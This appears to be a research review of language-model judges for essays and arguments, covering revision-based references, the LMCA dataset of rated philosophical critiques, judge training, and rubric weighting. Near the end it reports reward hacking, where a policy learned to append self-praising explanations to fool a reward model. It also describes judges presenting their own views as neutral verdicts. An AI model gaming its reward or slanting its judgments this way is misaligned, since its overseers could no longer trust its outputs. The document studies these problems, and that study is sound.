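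Choosing at random which text to revise is a weak point when the texts are arguments. Zhang and colleagues first tried revising each text separately, but the revision inevitably favoured the text it came from. When they asked for a single revision based on both texts, the results were forced and illogical mergers. Revising one at random, with the other as guidance, worked better on chatbot answers, which often share most of their content. But the reviser can't keep the conclusions of both A and C. If it starts from A, it will probably produce a better essay on A's side, and C is then judged against a reference that argues the opposite side. The random choice makes this fair on average over many pairs, but any single verdict could still depend on it.

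Zhang and colleagues also tried several references at once. They had the reviser write five revisions of a text, each aimed at one quality, such as accuracy, depth or creativity, and combined the judge's five verdicts by vote. On MT-Bench, agreement with people rose from 83.0% to 84.1% for GPT-4 and from 81.4% to 82.0% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. Although each revision aims to improve a different quality, nothing in the method makes the revisions reach different conclusions.

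### Can a revision expose a fluent error?

A revision helps the judge only if the reviser notices what is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a response converts 15 degrees Celsius to 77 degrees Fahrenheit, and the reviser corrects it to 59, so any judge comparing the two versions can see the mistake. When GPT-4o rated LLMBar texts for correctness from 1 to 5, it gave the revisions an average of 4.75 and the originals about 3.2. But GPT-4o may well miss the same errors the reviser missed, so its ratings are not independent evidence.

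The benefit was large on JudgeBench, whose pairs test factual and logical correctness. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 52.6%, close to guessing, to 63.7%, and GPT-4o's rose from 50.3% to 64.0%. Most of the improvement was on knowledge and reasoning questions.

A harder test gave much smaller gains. Zhang and colleagues took graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark and had GPT-4o write a wrong answer to each, then correct it using the official solution. The two answers in each pair read alike and differ mainly in whether they are right. Giving the judge a revision as its reference, instead of no reference, raised GPT-4o's accuracy in picking the right answer from 69.4% to 70.9% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 68.6% to 69.2%. When an error is fluent and the subject is difficult, asking for a revision seems to reveal little that the judge would otherwise miss.

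Zhang and colleagues argue that a missed error does no harm. They reason that if the reviser combines the good parts of two answers but leaves the error in, the result will be equally close to both, and the judge will do no worse than it would without a reference. This is plausible for two answers that mostly overlap. It is less convincing when the judge scores a single text, because the error would then appear in both the text and its reference, and the judge could easily take the match as confirmation. If the reviser returns the text unchanged, the judge compares the text with itself.

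This kind of error is harder to notice in an essay than in a temperature conversion. Suppose an essay uses "claim" to mean a moral right in its first half and a legal right in its second, and its conclusion depends on the switch. A reviser asked to make the essay clearer and deeper might polish both halves and keep the switch. The judge would then see two similar, well-written essays and give a high score. A fixed reference might not expose the error either, but its author didn't start from the flawed argument.

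A reviser told to make an essay more accurate could also fail in the opposite way, by treating C's conclusion as an error and rewriting C to say that the promise binds. The judge would then again be comparing C with a reference that takes the other side. None of the RevisEval benchmarks tests whether revisions preserve a disputed conclusion.

### The judge's own answer as the reference

In the GPQA test, the judges did worst with a reference they had written themselves. When GPT-4o answered the question first and used its answer as the reference, its accuracy fell from 69.4% to 60.3%, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 68.6% to 55.8%. A self-written reference can help slightly on easier material. The eleven open judges in Shi and colleagues' study agreed with people 73.3% of the time when the LLMBar prompt included their own answers, one percentage point more than with no reference.

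Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, examined when a judge's own answer is good enough to use as a reference. Eleven models answered questions, then decided whether answers from three weaker models were right. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the judges gave better verdicts with their own answers as references only if they could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets.

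They also measured how closely a judge's success at marking a question depended on its success at answering it, using a partial correlation to remove the effect of whether the answer being marked was right. On MMLU Pro, this correlation rose by about 0.29 on average when the judges used their own answers as references. On a set of writing tasks scored by human preference, the average rose from 0.28 to 0.79, and the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.93.

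Lin and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a developer can then choose a judge by how well it answers questions, but it is a concern for essays. A correlation of 0.93 means that, with few exceptions, the judge marked correctly when its own answer was right and incorrectly when its own answer was wrong. They acknowledge that such a judge may reject a correct answer because it doesn't match the judge's own mistake. A judge that writes its own essay on a disputed question before marking would probably hold other essays to the view it took, even if that view isn't a mistake. The tests used answers that were either right or wrong, so the strength of this effect on arguments is unknown.

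### When a reference hurts most judges

Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, found that even an ordinary reference from the dataset can make judges' scores worse. Ten judges scored, from 1 to 5, 500 responses in each of seven languages, with and without a reference answer. In 60 of the 70 combinations of judge and language, the judge's scores correlated less well with the human-based scores when it had the reference.

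Some of the drops were very large. In English, GLM-4-flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, fell from 0.63 to about 0.25, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.50 to 0.15. Stronger judges lost less or gained slightly. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B improved a little in English but did worse in the other six languages. Only Qwen2.5-72B generally benefited, improving in six of the seven languages by at most 0.064.

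This appears to contradict the pointwise results of Shi and colleagues, where a reference helped. The instructions may explain much of the difference. Chang and colleagues told the judge to score the response "based on the evaluation criteria and reference answer" and to reply with a single number and no explanation. The prompt didn't say what to do when a response differed from the reference. A weak judge could reasonably have treated it as a request to score similarity, but we can't tell from the correlations alone whether the judges did this or just scored less reliably because the prompt was longer.

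## Rating arguments instead of conclusions: the LMCA dataset

Chang and colleagues' judges had no instructions for a response that differed from the reference. In LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the judge reads a text that takes a position, then a critique of that position, and rates how well the critique is argued. This avoids the problem because a critique is supposed to disagree, so it can't lose marks merely for contradicting the position. The judge also doesn't have to decide which side is ultimately right.

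In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected positions on subjects including ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. They call a question "conceptual" if nobody has access to the true answer or to an accepted method of finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory is a conceptual question in this sense, unlike whether a chemical causes cancer.

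### Why arguments might be easier to rate

Cooper and colleagues claim that people can evaluate an argument about such a question with less dispute than its answer, especially if the argument responds to a particular text. In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob objects that it breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite. His objection is sensible if Alice hasn't mentioned infinite cases, but nearly irrelevant if she has limited her theory to finite ones. Bob could object instead that utilitarianism gives the wrong answer in trolley problems, where intuition seems to depend on more than consequences. That objection is more central to the theory, but it relies on intuition, whereas the one about infinity is hard to dispute. People can accept these assessments whether or not they are utilitarians.

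Their general evidence is that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but the two sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is suggestive, though it is easier to agree that an argument is important than to agree on how strong it is.

In the promise example, this approach would treat the reference essay, which says the promise still binds, as the position and essay C's argument about claims and waivers as a critique of it. C would then no longer lose marks for differing from the reference essay, as it did under the likeness judge. Essay B, used as a critique of C, would score low because the LMCA rubric gives low scores to critiques that only express disagreement. But LMCA covers only arguments against a given text, so it doesn't test whether a judge can grade an essay that builds its own case.

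### Seven ratings for each critique

Raters give each critique seven numbers between 0 and 1.

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
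| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

A critique's correctness and strength can differ. A critique made up of true but trivial complaints can score 1 for correctness without weakening the position it criticizes. A critique with nine bad arguments and one good one scores lower for correctness, but should get as much credit for refuting the position as if it had made only the good one.

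The rubric defines centrality and strength in terms of confidence. Suppose someone's position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z, so Z is 75% likely. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3, because if X were false, the probability of Z would fall by a third, from 75% to 50%. If the critique removes half of a reader's confidence in X, its strength is 0.5. The product of centrality and strength, 1/6, is roughly the share of the position that the critique refutes.

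Cooper and colleagues multiply centrality by strength because raters often can't tell which of the two should be low. Suppose a critic says that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails an important test, and the test turns out not to matter. One rater may say the critic attacks a central claim and fails, and give a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.2. Another may say the critic succeeds against a minor claim, and give 0.2 and 1. The product is 0.2 either way, so their verdicts match. Something similar happened with a real critique of approval voting in the dataset. Cooper rated its centrality 0.50 and its strength 0.67, while another rater, Lukas Finnveden, gave 0.34 and 0.94. Their products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both gave the critique 0.35 overall.

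The overall rating starts from this product, and the rater then adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. Insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation in a muddled text full of errors might get only 0.5. Originality therefore counts for little in its own right, but it isn't penalised either, since raters must judge each critique as if they had never thought of any objection to the position.

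Several other rules keep the rater's own conclusion from affecting the score. Raters imagine someone who finds the position compelling and ask how much the critique should lower that person's confidence. Appeals to authority don't count, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" has a strength of 0 as an objection to dualism. A point also gets little or no credit if it is so obvious that anyone who held the position would already have taken it into account.

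The seven dimensions are quality criteria in the sense that none of them requires a critique to reach a particular answer. But a rater still has to judge whether the critique's claims are true. If the rater can't check a claim, they have to estimate how likely it is to be true, which leaves some room for opinion.

### A bad objection with the right conclusion

One position in the dataset is meant to refute the common view that facts alone can't establish a moral conclusion. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to the position, both premises are descriptive, since one is about what somebody believes and the other is about whether her beliefs are true, yet together they entail a moral conclusion.

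According to one critique, the argument doesn't get from "is" to "ought" because the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. The objection fails because reporting a belief doesn't commit anyone to it. Someone who thinks all morality is an illusion can still accept that Aunt Dahlia has this belief about Bertie.

Another critique is that the "ought" is already in the premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Accepting that premise means accepting that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. The same experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

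Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9. Its response correctly identified the premise as describing a belief, which is why the objection fails, but then stated that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and gave the critique full marks for correctness. Cooper and colleagues list this among the model's largest mistakes and consider it fairly typical of model failures, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict without much thought. Adding worked examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes.

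The two critiques reach the same conclusion and open with nearly the same sentence. A criterion that checks only the conclusion, such as "the critique denies that the argument gets from 'is' to 'ought'", would pass both. A judge that scores similarity to the good critique would probably give the bad one a high mark too. To tell them apart, a judge has to follow the reasoning, and no rubric can replace that step.

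### How closely the raters agree

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the paper's version of the dataset, and five colleagues rated smaller numbers. To compare two sets of ratings, the paper uses a weighted distance:

0.5|Δoverall| + 0.2|Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1|Δclarity| + 0.1|Δcorrectness| + 0.05|Δdead weight| + 0.05|Δsingle issue|,

where Δ is the difference between the two ratings. If the human rater gives a clarity below 0.5, only clarity and the overall rating count, half each, because the other ratings of an unintelligible critique mean little. Claude Opus 4 and Cooper differed by 0.9 on the overall rating of the bad is-ought critique, by 0.9 on the product and by 1 on correctness. Their distance was therefore 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10, or 0.73.

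The table shows the average distance from Cooper's first ratings for three colleagues and for GPT-5, then the best model.

| Colleague | Critiques rated by both | Colleague's distance | GPT-5's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

Each colleague was closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, though the margins of error overlap slightly for Kastner.

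In a more careful test, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours, and were told to change a rating only for reasons related to the argument itself. Individual raters differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5 differed from it by 0.169. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because the average is made up of their own ratings.

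Some of the early disagreement seems to have come from oversights. Before seeing anyone else's ratings, Cooper rechecked most of her own with access to the best judge models' verdicts, which reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She found that the rechecking helped much more than the models' verdicts did. Most other large disagreements arose because raters read a position or critique differently, or had different standards for how much detail a refutation needs.

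By the end, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters. The raters agreed closely on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. Cooper and colleagues' argument predicts this, but it is a single example.

Three large disagreements remained, and one of them shows where the case for rating arguments instead of conclusions is weakest. It concerns a critique of the position that poverty doesn't make people less free because only active interference by others can do that. The critique imagines one person born without legs and another whose government removes their legs at birth, and argues that it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, and three colleagues gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. Its force depends on how compelling the reader finds the example,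 and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that such intuitions often correlate with the reader's view of the conclusion.

Raters' background knowledge can also let the conclusion affect their scores. Another position compares choosing an embryo that will be deaf with deafening a newborn, and one critique of it relies on the principle that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find that principle attractive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. Raters had to decide whether to score the critique on their first impression or in light of those objections, and they didn't always agree.

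The evidence supports the claim that a few careful people can rate arguments consistently. It doesn't establish that rating conclusions would have been harder, since the same raters didn't score conclusions for comparison. The raters were also close colleagues, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a different group might have disagreed more about conclusions and intuitions. Even so, these ratings are a much better standard than those in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study, where the markers barely agreed on the order of the essays. The time the raters spent may be part of the reason. They took 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short position and critique, and some critiques took more than half an hour, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, an early release notice.

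### Measuring a judge by its ranking errors

To compare models, the 2025 paper mainly uses the weighted pairwise ranking error. For each pair of critiques of the same position, the error is 0 if the judge ranks them in the same order as the expert. If the judge reverses the order, the error is the gap between the expert's two overall ratings, and if the judge ties them, the error is half that gap. The metric averages these errors over all pairs for a position, then over positions.

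Suppose an expert gives three critiques 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a judge gives them 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2.

| Pair | Expert's ratings | Judge's ratings | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0 |

The ranking error is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. If the judge had reversed only critiques 2 and 3, which the expert considered closer in quality, the error would have been 0.3 / 3, or 0.10. A judge that guessed would average 0.27, half the error of one that reversed every pair.

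Cooper and colleagues chose a ranking measure because models use the scale differently. By mean squared error, only a few frontier models did better than a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average rating of a little over 0.3. But a ranking doesn't measure absolute quality. If Claude Opus 4 had given the good is-ought critique 0.95, its 0.9 for the worthless one would not have caused a ranking error.

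The paper reports results for more than 40 models, tested against Cooper's ratings on 856 pairs. The table gives a selection.

| Judge | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |

GPT-5's error was a little less than half that of random ratings, and the weakest models did no better than chance. Newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones from the same company. The ranking shows no sign that training chatbots to please users or avoid controversy has made newer models worse at questioning accepted ideas, a possibility Cooper and colleagues had considered.

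The extended reasoning that companies train for mathematics and coding made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, both well within the margins of error. The basic prompt already told every model to think step by step, so these results don't show that reasoning is useless to a judge. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that reasoning skills learned on problems with checkable answers don't carry over well to philosophy.

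### The 2026 dataset and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA has grown since the paper, and its main score has changed too, so results from the two versions aren't comparable.

| | 2025 paper | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Main score | Ranking error (lower is better) | Correlation × 100 (higher is better) |

The research group Epoch AI, which republishes the results, describes the new score as the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. The dataset's creators estimate, based on how well the experts agree, that an ideal judge would score about 85, because the ratings contain noise that no judge could predict.

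Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine LMCA with two other tests. LMCA counts for 60% of the index. ACCoRD counts for 20% and checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for instance that it never considers "A and B" more probable than A alone. DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, counts for the other 20%. The ceiling is 85 on LMCA and 100 on each of the other two, so the ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91.

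In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, at 73.6. DTBench and ACCoRD together contribute at most 40 points, so the model's LMCA score was at least (73.6 − 40) / 0.6 = 56. It was probably somewhat higher, because models rarely get full marks on either test. Cooper and colleagues report that the best LMCA scores are still well below 85, but they loosely expect scores to start levelling off near the ceiling around August 2027.

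These results look much better than those on TASTE, where the best model barely beat chance at choosing between research proposals. LMCA is probably easier because each critique has a specific target and many are plainly bad. The proposals in TASTE don't come with a text to check them against.

A judge can also get a respectable correlation score without following the arguments. According to the 2025 paper, the model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, while the long ones its creators wrote are almost always strong. In a made-up example, half the critiques come from people and average 0.5, half come from models and average 0.15, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.35. A judge that could recognise only whether a person or a model wrote each critique, and gave every critique its group's average, would have a correlation of 0.5 with the experts and a score of 50.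 The same shortcut can reduce the ranking error wherever a position has critiques of both kinds.

The human raters weren't shown where a critique came from, but according to the paper, they could often tell. If knowing the source influenced their ratings, the standard used to judge the models would have the same bias.

### Scoring an argument that nobody has rated

LMCA can also help a judge rate a new argument. In Cooper and colleagues' example, a position already has three rated arguments against it, and a model writes a fourth. Another model, acting as the judge, receives the rubric and the three earlier arguments with their ratings, then rates the new one.

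The rated arguments show the judge what kind of argument gets a 0.2 or a 0.9 on this position. They may include bad arguments as well as good ones, and unlike a reference, they don't show what the new argument should say. On the is-ought position, a judge that had seen the critique about Aunt Dahlia's belief rated 0 would be much less likely to give 0.9 to the same objection in other words.

Cooper and colleagues call the resulting ratings "fairly accurate" but give no figure. They could measure the accuracy by leaving one rated argument out of the examples, having the judge score it using the rest, and comparing that score with the expert rating. The examples could also cause anchoring if the judge treats the best one as a model to match and marks down a sound objection of a new kind. Running the test separately on arguments that resemble a highly rated example and on equally good ones that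 don't would show whether this happens.

The method also needs enough examples. The current dataset averages 2.6 arguments per position, and in the 2025 version more than a third of positions had only one. The index doesn't yet include a score for how well models write arguments, though Cooper and colleagues hope to add one.

### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a model to rate as the experts do. The team prompted the open model Qwen 3.6-27B to give a single digit from 0 to 9 without any written reasoning. They then averaged all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, rather than using only the most likely digit. If the probabilities are 20% for 6, 50% for 7 and 30% for 8, the rating is 7.1. This method gives the same rating every time and takes far less compute than collecting several written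 verdicts. Because the model writes no reasoning, the experts have to supply only ratings for training.

Qwen's ranking error was only slightly higher without written reasoning (0.108) than with it (0.100). For Claude Opus 4.8, the errors were 0.065 and 0.050, although the team had to approximate the version without reasoning.

For training, they spread the expert's rating into a bell curve over the ten digits, so that a near miss costs less than a large one. The training then minimises

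−Σ t(k) log p(k),

where the sum runs over the ten digits, t(k) is the height of the curve at digit k and p(k) is the probability that the model gives it. If the training target were only the average, the model could meet an expert rating of 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, which isn't a middling verdict at all.

The team split the data five ways and, for each split, trained the judge for three passes over the training critiques. Its ranking error on held-out critiques fell in all five splits. On average, training closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

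Most of the improvement came from more accurate ratings of bad critiques. One test split contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, Qwen gave these an average of 0.72 and rated 29% of them 0.9 or higher. It gave 42 equally bad critiques written by people an average of 0.62 and rated 10% of them 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of the critiques in either group that high.

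A judge could also achieve this by never giving anything a high score. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking errors were also lower, and lowering every score equally would leave the order unchanged. The 29% probably also overstates how often an ordinary bad critique would fool Qwen. LMCA's model-written critiques were selected partly using judge models, and they deliberately include some that those judges had wrongly rated highly.

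The team then tested whether the judge had merely learned to recognise the style of model-written text. When they paraphrased the critiques, the trained judge kept its advantage over the untrained model. It also rated the paraphrases almost the same as the originals, but so did the untrained model, which overrated worthless critiques. Stable ratings under paraphrase are therefore weak evidence that a judge follows an argument. The preserved advantage is better evidence because it rules out memorised wording as the explanation, though the judge could still rely on cues that survive paraphrasing, such as how specific a critique is.

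Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, and the trained judge did worse than the original model in two of the five splits. The team suspected they had stopped training too early, so they trained for twelve passes on one split. For this run they used 262 critiques instead of 343, to leave some for validation.

| Ranking error on one split | Original model | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
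| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

Longer training helped considerably in both languages. However, three passes had already improved the Mandarin results on this split, and it is still unknown whether longer training would help the Mandarin results recover on the two splits where training had made them worse.

### One rater's standards, and a policy that learns to meet them

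A judge trained on LMCA learns mainly from one person, Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the current set. The other raters' agreement with her suggests that her ratings aren't idiosyncratic within their group, but it can't show that philosophers with other training would accept them. If the whole group undervalues some style of argument, the trained judge will probably learn to undervalue it too, and agreement within the group won't reveal the problem. Recruiting raters from rival schools of thought would be a better check than collecting more ratings from the same people. Outsiders can't easily run that check because they have to request access to the dataset.

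It is also unclear how well the trained judge would work as a reward. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* calls training a policy against such a judge a natural next step and expects the policy to find many ways to exploit it. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment yet. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used LMCA only to check whether training models to avoid risk had changed their conceptual reasoning.

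The critiques in LMCA were selected because other judges had found them hard or had overrated them. Even this fairly weak selection produced a set in which the untrained Qwen model rated 29% of the worthless model-written critiques 0.9 or higher. Training a policy would select much more strongly, over many thousands of attempts, for whatever its own judge overrates. The trained judge rejected the worthless critiques in LMCA, but nobody had selected them to fool it. It also scores one critique at a time, like the reward model in Jia and colleagues' study, where the policy learned to append long explanations praising its own work.

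## Whether a quality rubric keeps out the judge's own opinion

Like LMCA's rating dimensions, any rubric of quality criteria leaves some decisions to the judge, such as whether a writer's claims are true. With no reference in the prompt, the judge's own view of the question may influence those decisions and become the anchor. Essay C would then lose marks for its conclusion. A rubric can also fail when the judge's opinion has no influence, by giving most of its points to polished, conventional writing. Any essay with a good argument but rough prose would lose marks, whichever side it took.

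### Models that stay neutral until they have to judge

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested whether models take sides on questions that divide people. They collected about 900 questions, each with two defensible answers, from ten datasets. Where a dataset recorded people's answers, they generally kept a question only if the more popular answer had at most 70% of the vote. Other questions came from sources that treat them as open, such as a list of unsolved scientific problems. A model also wrote 100 questions of taste, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends.

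Five models first answered the questions directly and could call a question debatable. Each model then judged two short answers, one for each side, written by another copy of itself. A pairwise judge counted as neutral if it declared a tie, and a pointwise judge if it gave both answers the same score. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model stayed neutral, averaged over the ten datasets.

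| Model | Answering directly | Pairwise judge | Pointwise judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61 | 6 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 11 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | under 1 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | under 1 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 13 | 33 |

The models took a side on 12% to 39% of questions when answering, but on at least 87% when judging pairs. On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku looks equally neutral when answering and when judging pointwise. But on public controversies from the debate site ProCon, it was neutral in 90% of its answers and only 18% of its pointwise judgments.

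This is weaker evidence of opinion than it looks, because the judges had to assess qualities such as accuracy and depth, and one answer may have been better. Pairwise judges also rarely declare ties, as Tripathi and colleagues found, and a judge that always favours the first answer would never declare one, whatever its opinion on the question.

One of the study's checks suggests that the judges weren't simply favouring the side they agreed with. When GPT-4o compared a bare "yes" with a bare "no" on the ProCon questions, it declared a tie 98% of the time, up from 18% with full answers. If its opinion alone had decided the verdicts, it should have been able to pick a side from one-word answers. Perhaps GPT-4o found those answers too short to compare, but the arguments in the full answers probably mattered too. Even so, the model that wrote those arguments may have argued better for the side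 it favours.

Radharapu and colleagues also had models debate each question before a judge. Changing the debaters barely affected how often a given judge declared a tie, and the researchers take this as a sign that the judge's stance is inherent. But a stable rate of ties doesn't show that the same side kept winning.

### Two criteria and two weightings

The judge's opinion can easily enter if a rubric lists criteria without saying how to weigh them. Suppose a rubric for the promise essays has two yes-or-no criteria, answering the strongest objection to the essay's position and being easy to follow. Essay C meets only the first, and essay B meets only the second.

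| Criterion | B | C | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the strongest objection | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Is easy to follow | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

C wins by 0.7 to 0.3 under the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin under the second. The rubric allows both weightings, so it doesn't determine a winner. A judge that dislikes C's conclusion could choose B for its clarity, and nobody could show that it had broken a rule. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "normative smuggling" for cases where a model substitutes its own criteria for the user's and presents the result as neutral.

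Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give an exact test for whether a rubric supports a winner. If xₖ is C's lead over B on criterion k and wₖ is that criterion's weight, C's overall lead is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

The rubric supports a winner only if this sum has the same sign under every weighting it allows. Here x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, so C's lead is w₁ − w₂, which is 0.4 under one weighting and −0.4 under the other. If the rubric's author requires that answering the objection carry at least 60% of the weight, C's lead is at least 0.2 and C wins.

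To see what judges do when the criteria don't support a winner, Pan and colleagues generated 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as addition, with five criteria including correctness and concision. Six open models, with extended reasoning turned off where they had it, saw only which answer was ahead on each criterion. The researchers told the models to name a winner only if it was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, and not to invent weights or count which answer won more criteria.

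In 1,345 of the pairs, each answer was better in some respect, so the correct verdict was "undetermined". The share of these pairs in which a model named a winner ranged from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B. The models made no mistakes on the other 2,855 pairs.

These judges had no text to form an opinion about. When Pan and colleagues swapped the two answers, the models chose the same unsupported winner both times in 577 cases, and it was always the answer ahead on more criteria. Many of the other choices depended on position. GLM-4-9B chose the same position both times for 766 of the pairs, and so picked two different winners. For essays, counting criteria could do as much harm as opinion. If a rubric has ten criteria for form and two for reasoning, the count will usually favour the essay with better form.

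A stated rule helps a stronger judge considerably. The frontier model GPT-6.1-sol read the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. With no rule for trade-offs, it named a winner in 176 of 400 verdicts, and in 119 of those it didn't state which trade-off it had made. With the strict rule, it never named a winner. The required output format changed along with the rule, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

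However, a trade-off rule only controls how the judge combines its scores. Pan and colleagues also used 23 pairs of chatbot answers for which four people agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness didn't all favour the same answer. Despite the strict rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid verdicts. It had applied the rule correctly to its own scores, but those scores differed from the people's. Similarly, a judge that disagrees with C could decide that C doesn't answer the objection, and no rule about weights would correct that.

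People also seem to disagree mostly over how to score the individual criteria. The strict rule contradicted a person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it was applied to that person's own criterion scores, and in 28.8% when it was applied to the average scores of three other people.

### Expert criteria for moral reasoning

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, tried to score moral reasoning without scoring the verdict. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. The criteria cover whether a response identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, weighs the considerations logically, gives useful guidance and avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), and a second expert reviewed every rubric.

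A judge model decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the score depends on the weights of the criteria it meets. Chiu and colleagues chose GPT-oss-120b as the judge, and it matched expert decisions with an F1 of at least 0.76 for every group of responses they checked. On average across 14 models, the reasoning met 81% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 48% of those on weighing considerations logically.

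Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-analysed the benchmark and quote some of its criteria:

- For a dispute over retracting a research paper, the response "shows how the conclusion follows from the earlier considerations".
- For a student invited to the prom by a disabled classmate, it explains that not going could breed resentment towards the friend.
- For a patient unsure about taking medication, it describes the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice.
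- For an AI deciding whether to release cooling aerosols in a heat wave, it advocates major action without public knowledge.

None of these criteria directly awards points for a yes or a no. The first concerns only quality. The second and third each require a point that supports one side, though a writer on the other side could raise it and answer it. The fourth, which presumably has a negative weight, counts against a particular recommendation. So do the criteria on harmful or illegal advice, which make up about 8% of the total. A response can therefore lose marks for its verdict, and this is sometimes intended.

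Chiu and colleagues tested whether the rubrics favour one conclusion over the other. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. The two groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference chance could easily explain (p = 0.56).

This test could easily miss the bias it was meant to detect. Suppose every rubric gave an extra 0.2 to the more cautious conclusion. Because of the random assignment, each group would argue for caution in about half the dilemmas, so both averages would rise by about 0.1 and the groups would still look equal. A better test would compare the two essays within each dilemma and check whether their scores differ more than those of two equally good essays on the same side.

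Zhu and Lazar give a reason to suspect that many of the criteria are too narrow. Under the experts' instructions, criteria should reflect what most good responses would include, not just one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked the 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark against this standard, and a second model reviewed its proposed rewrites. This process changed 44% of the criteria. The criterion about ignoring a therapist's advice became one about how the response handles both the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating.

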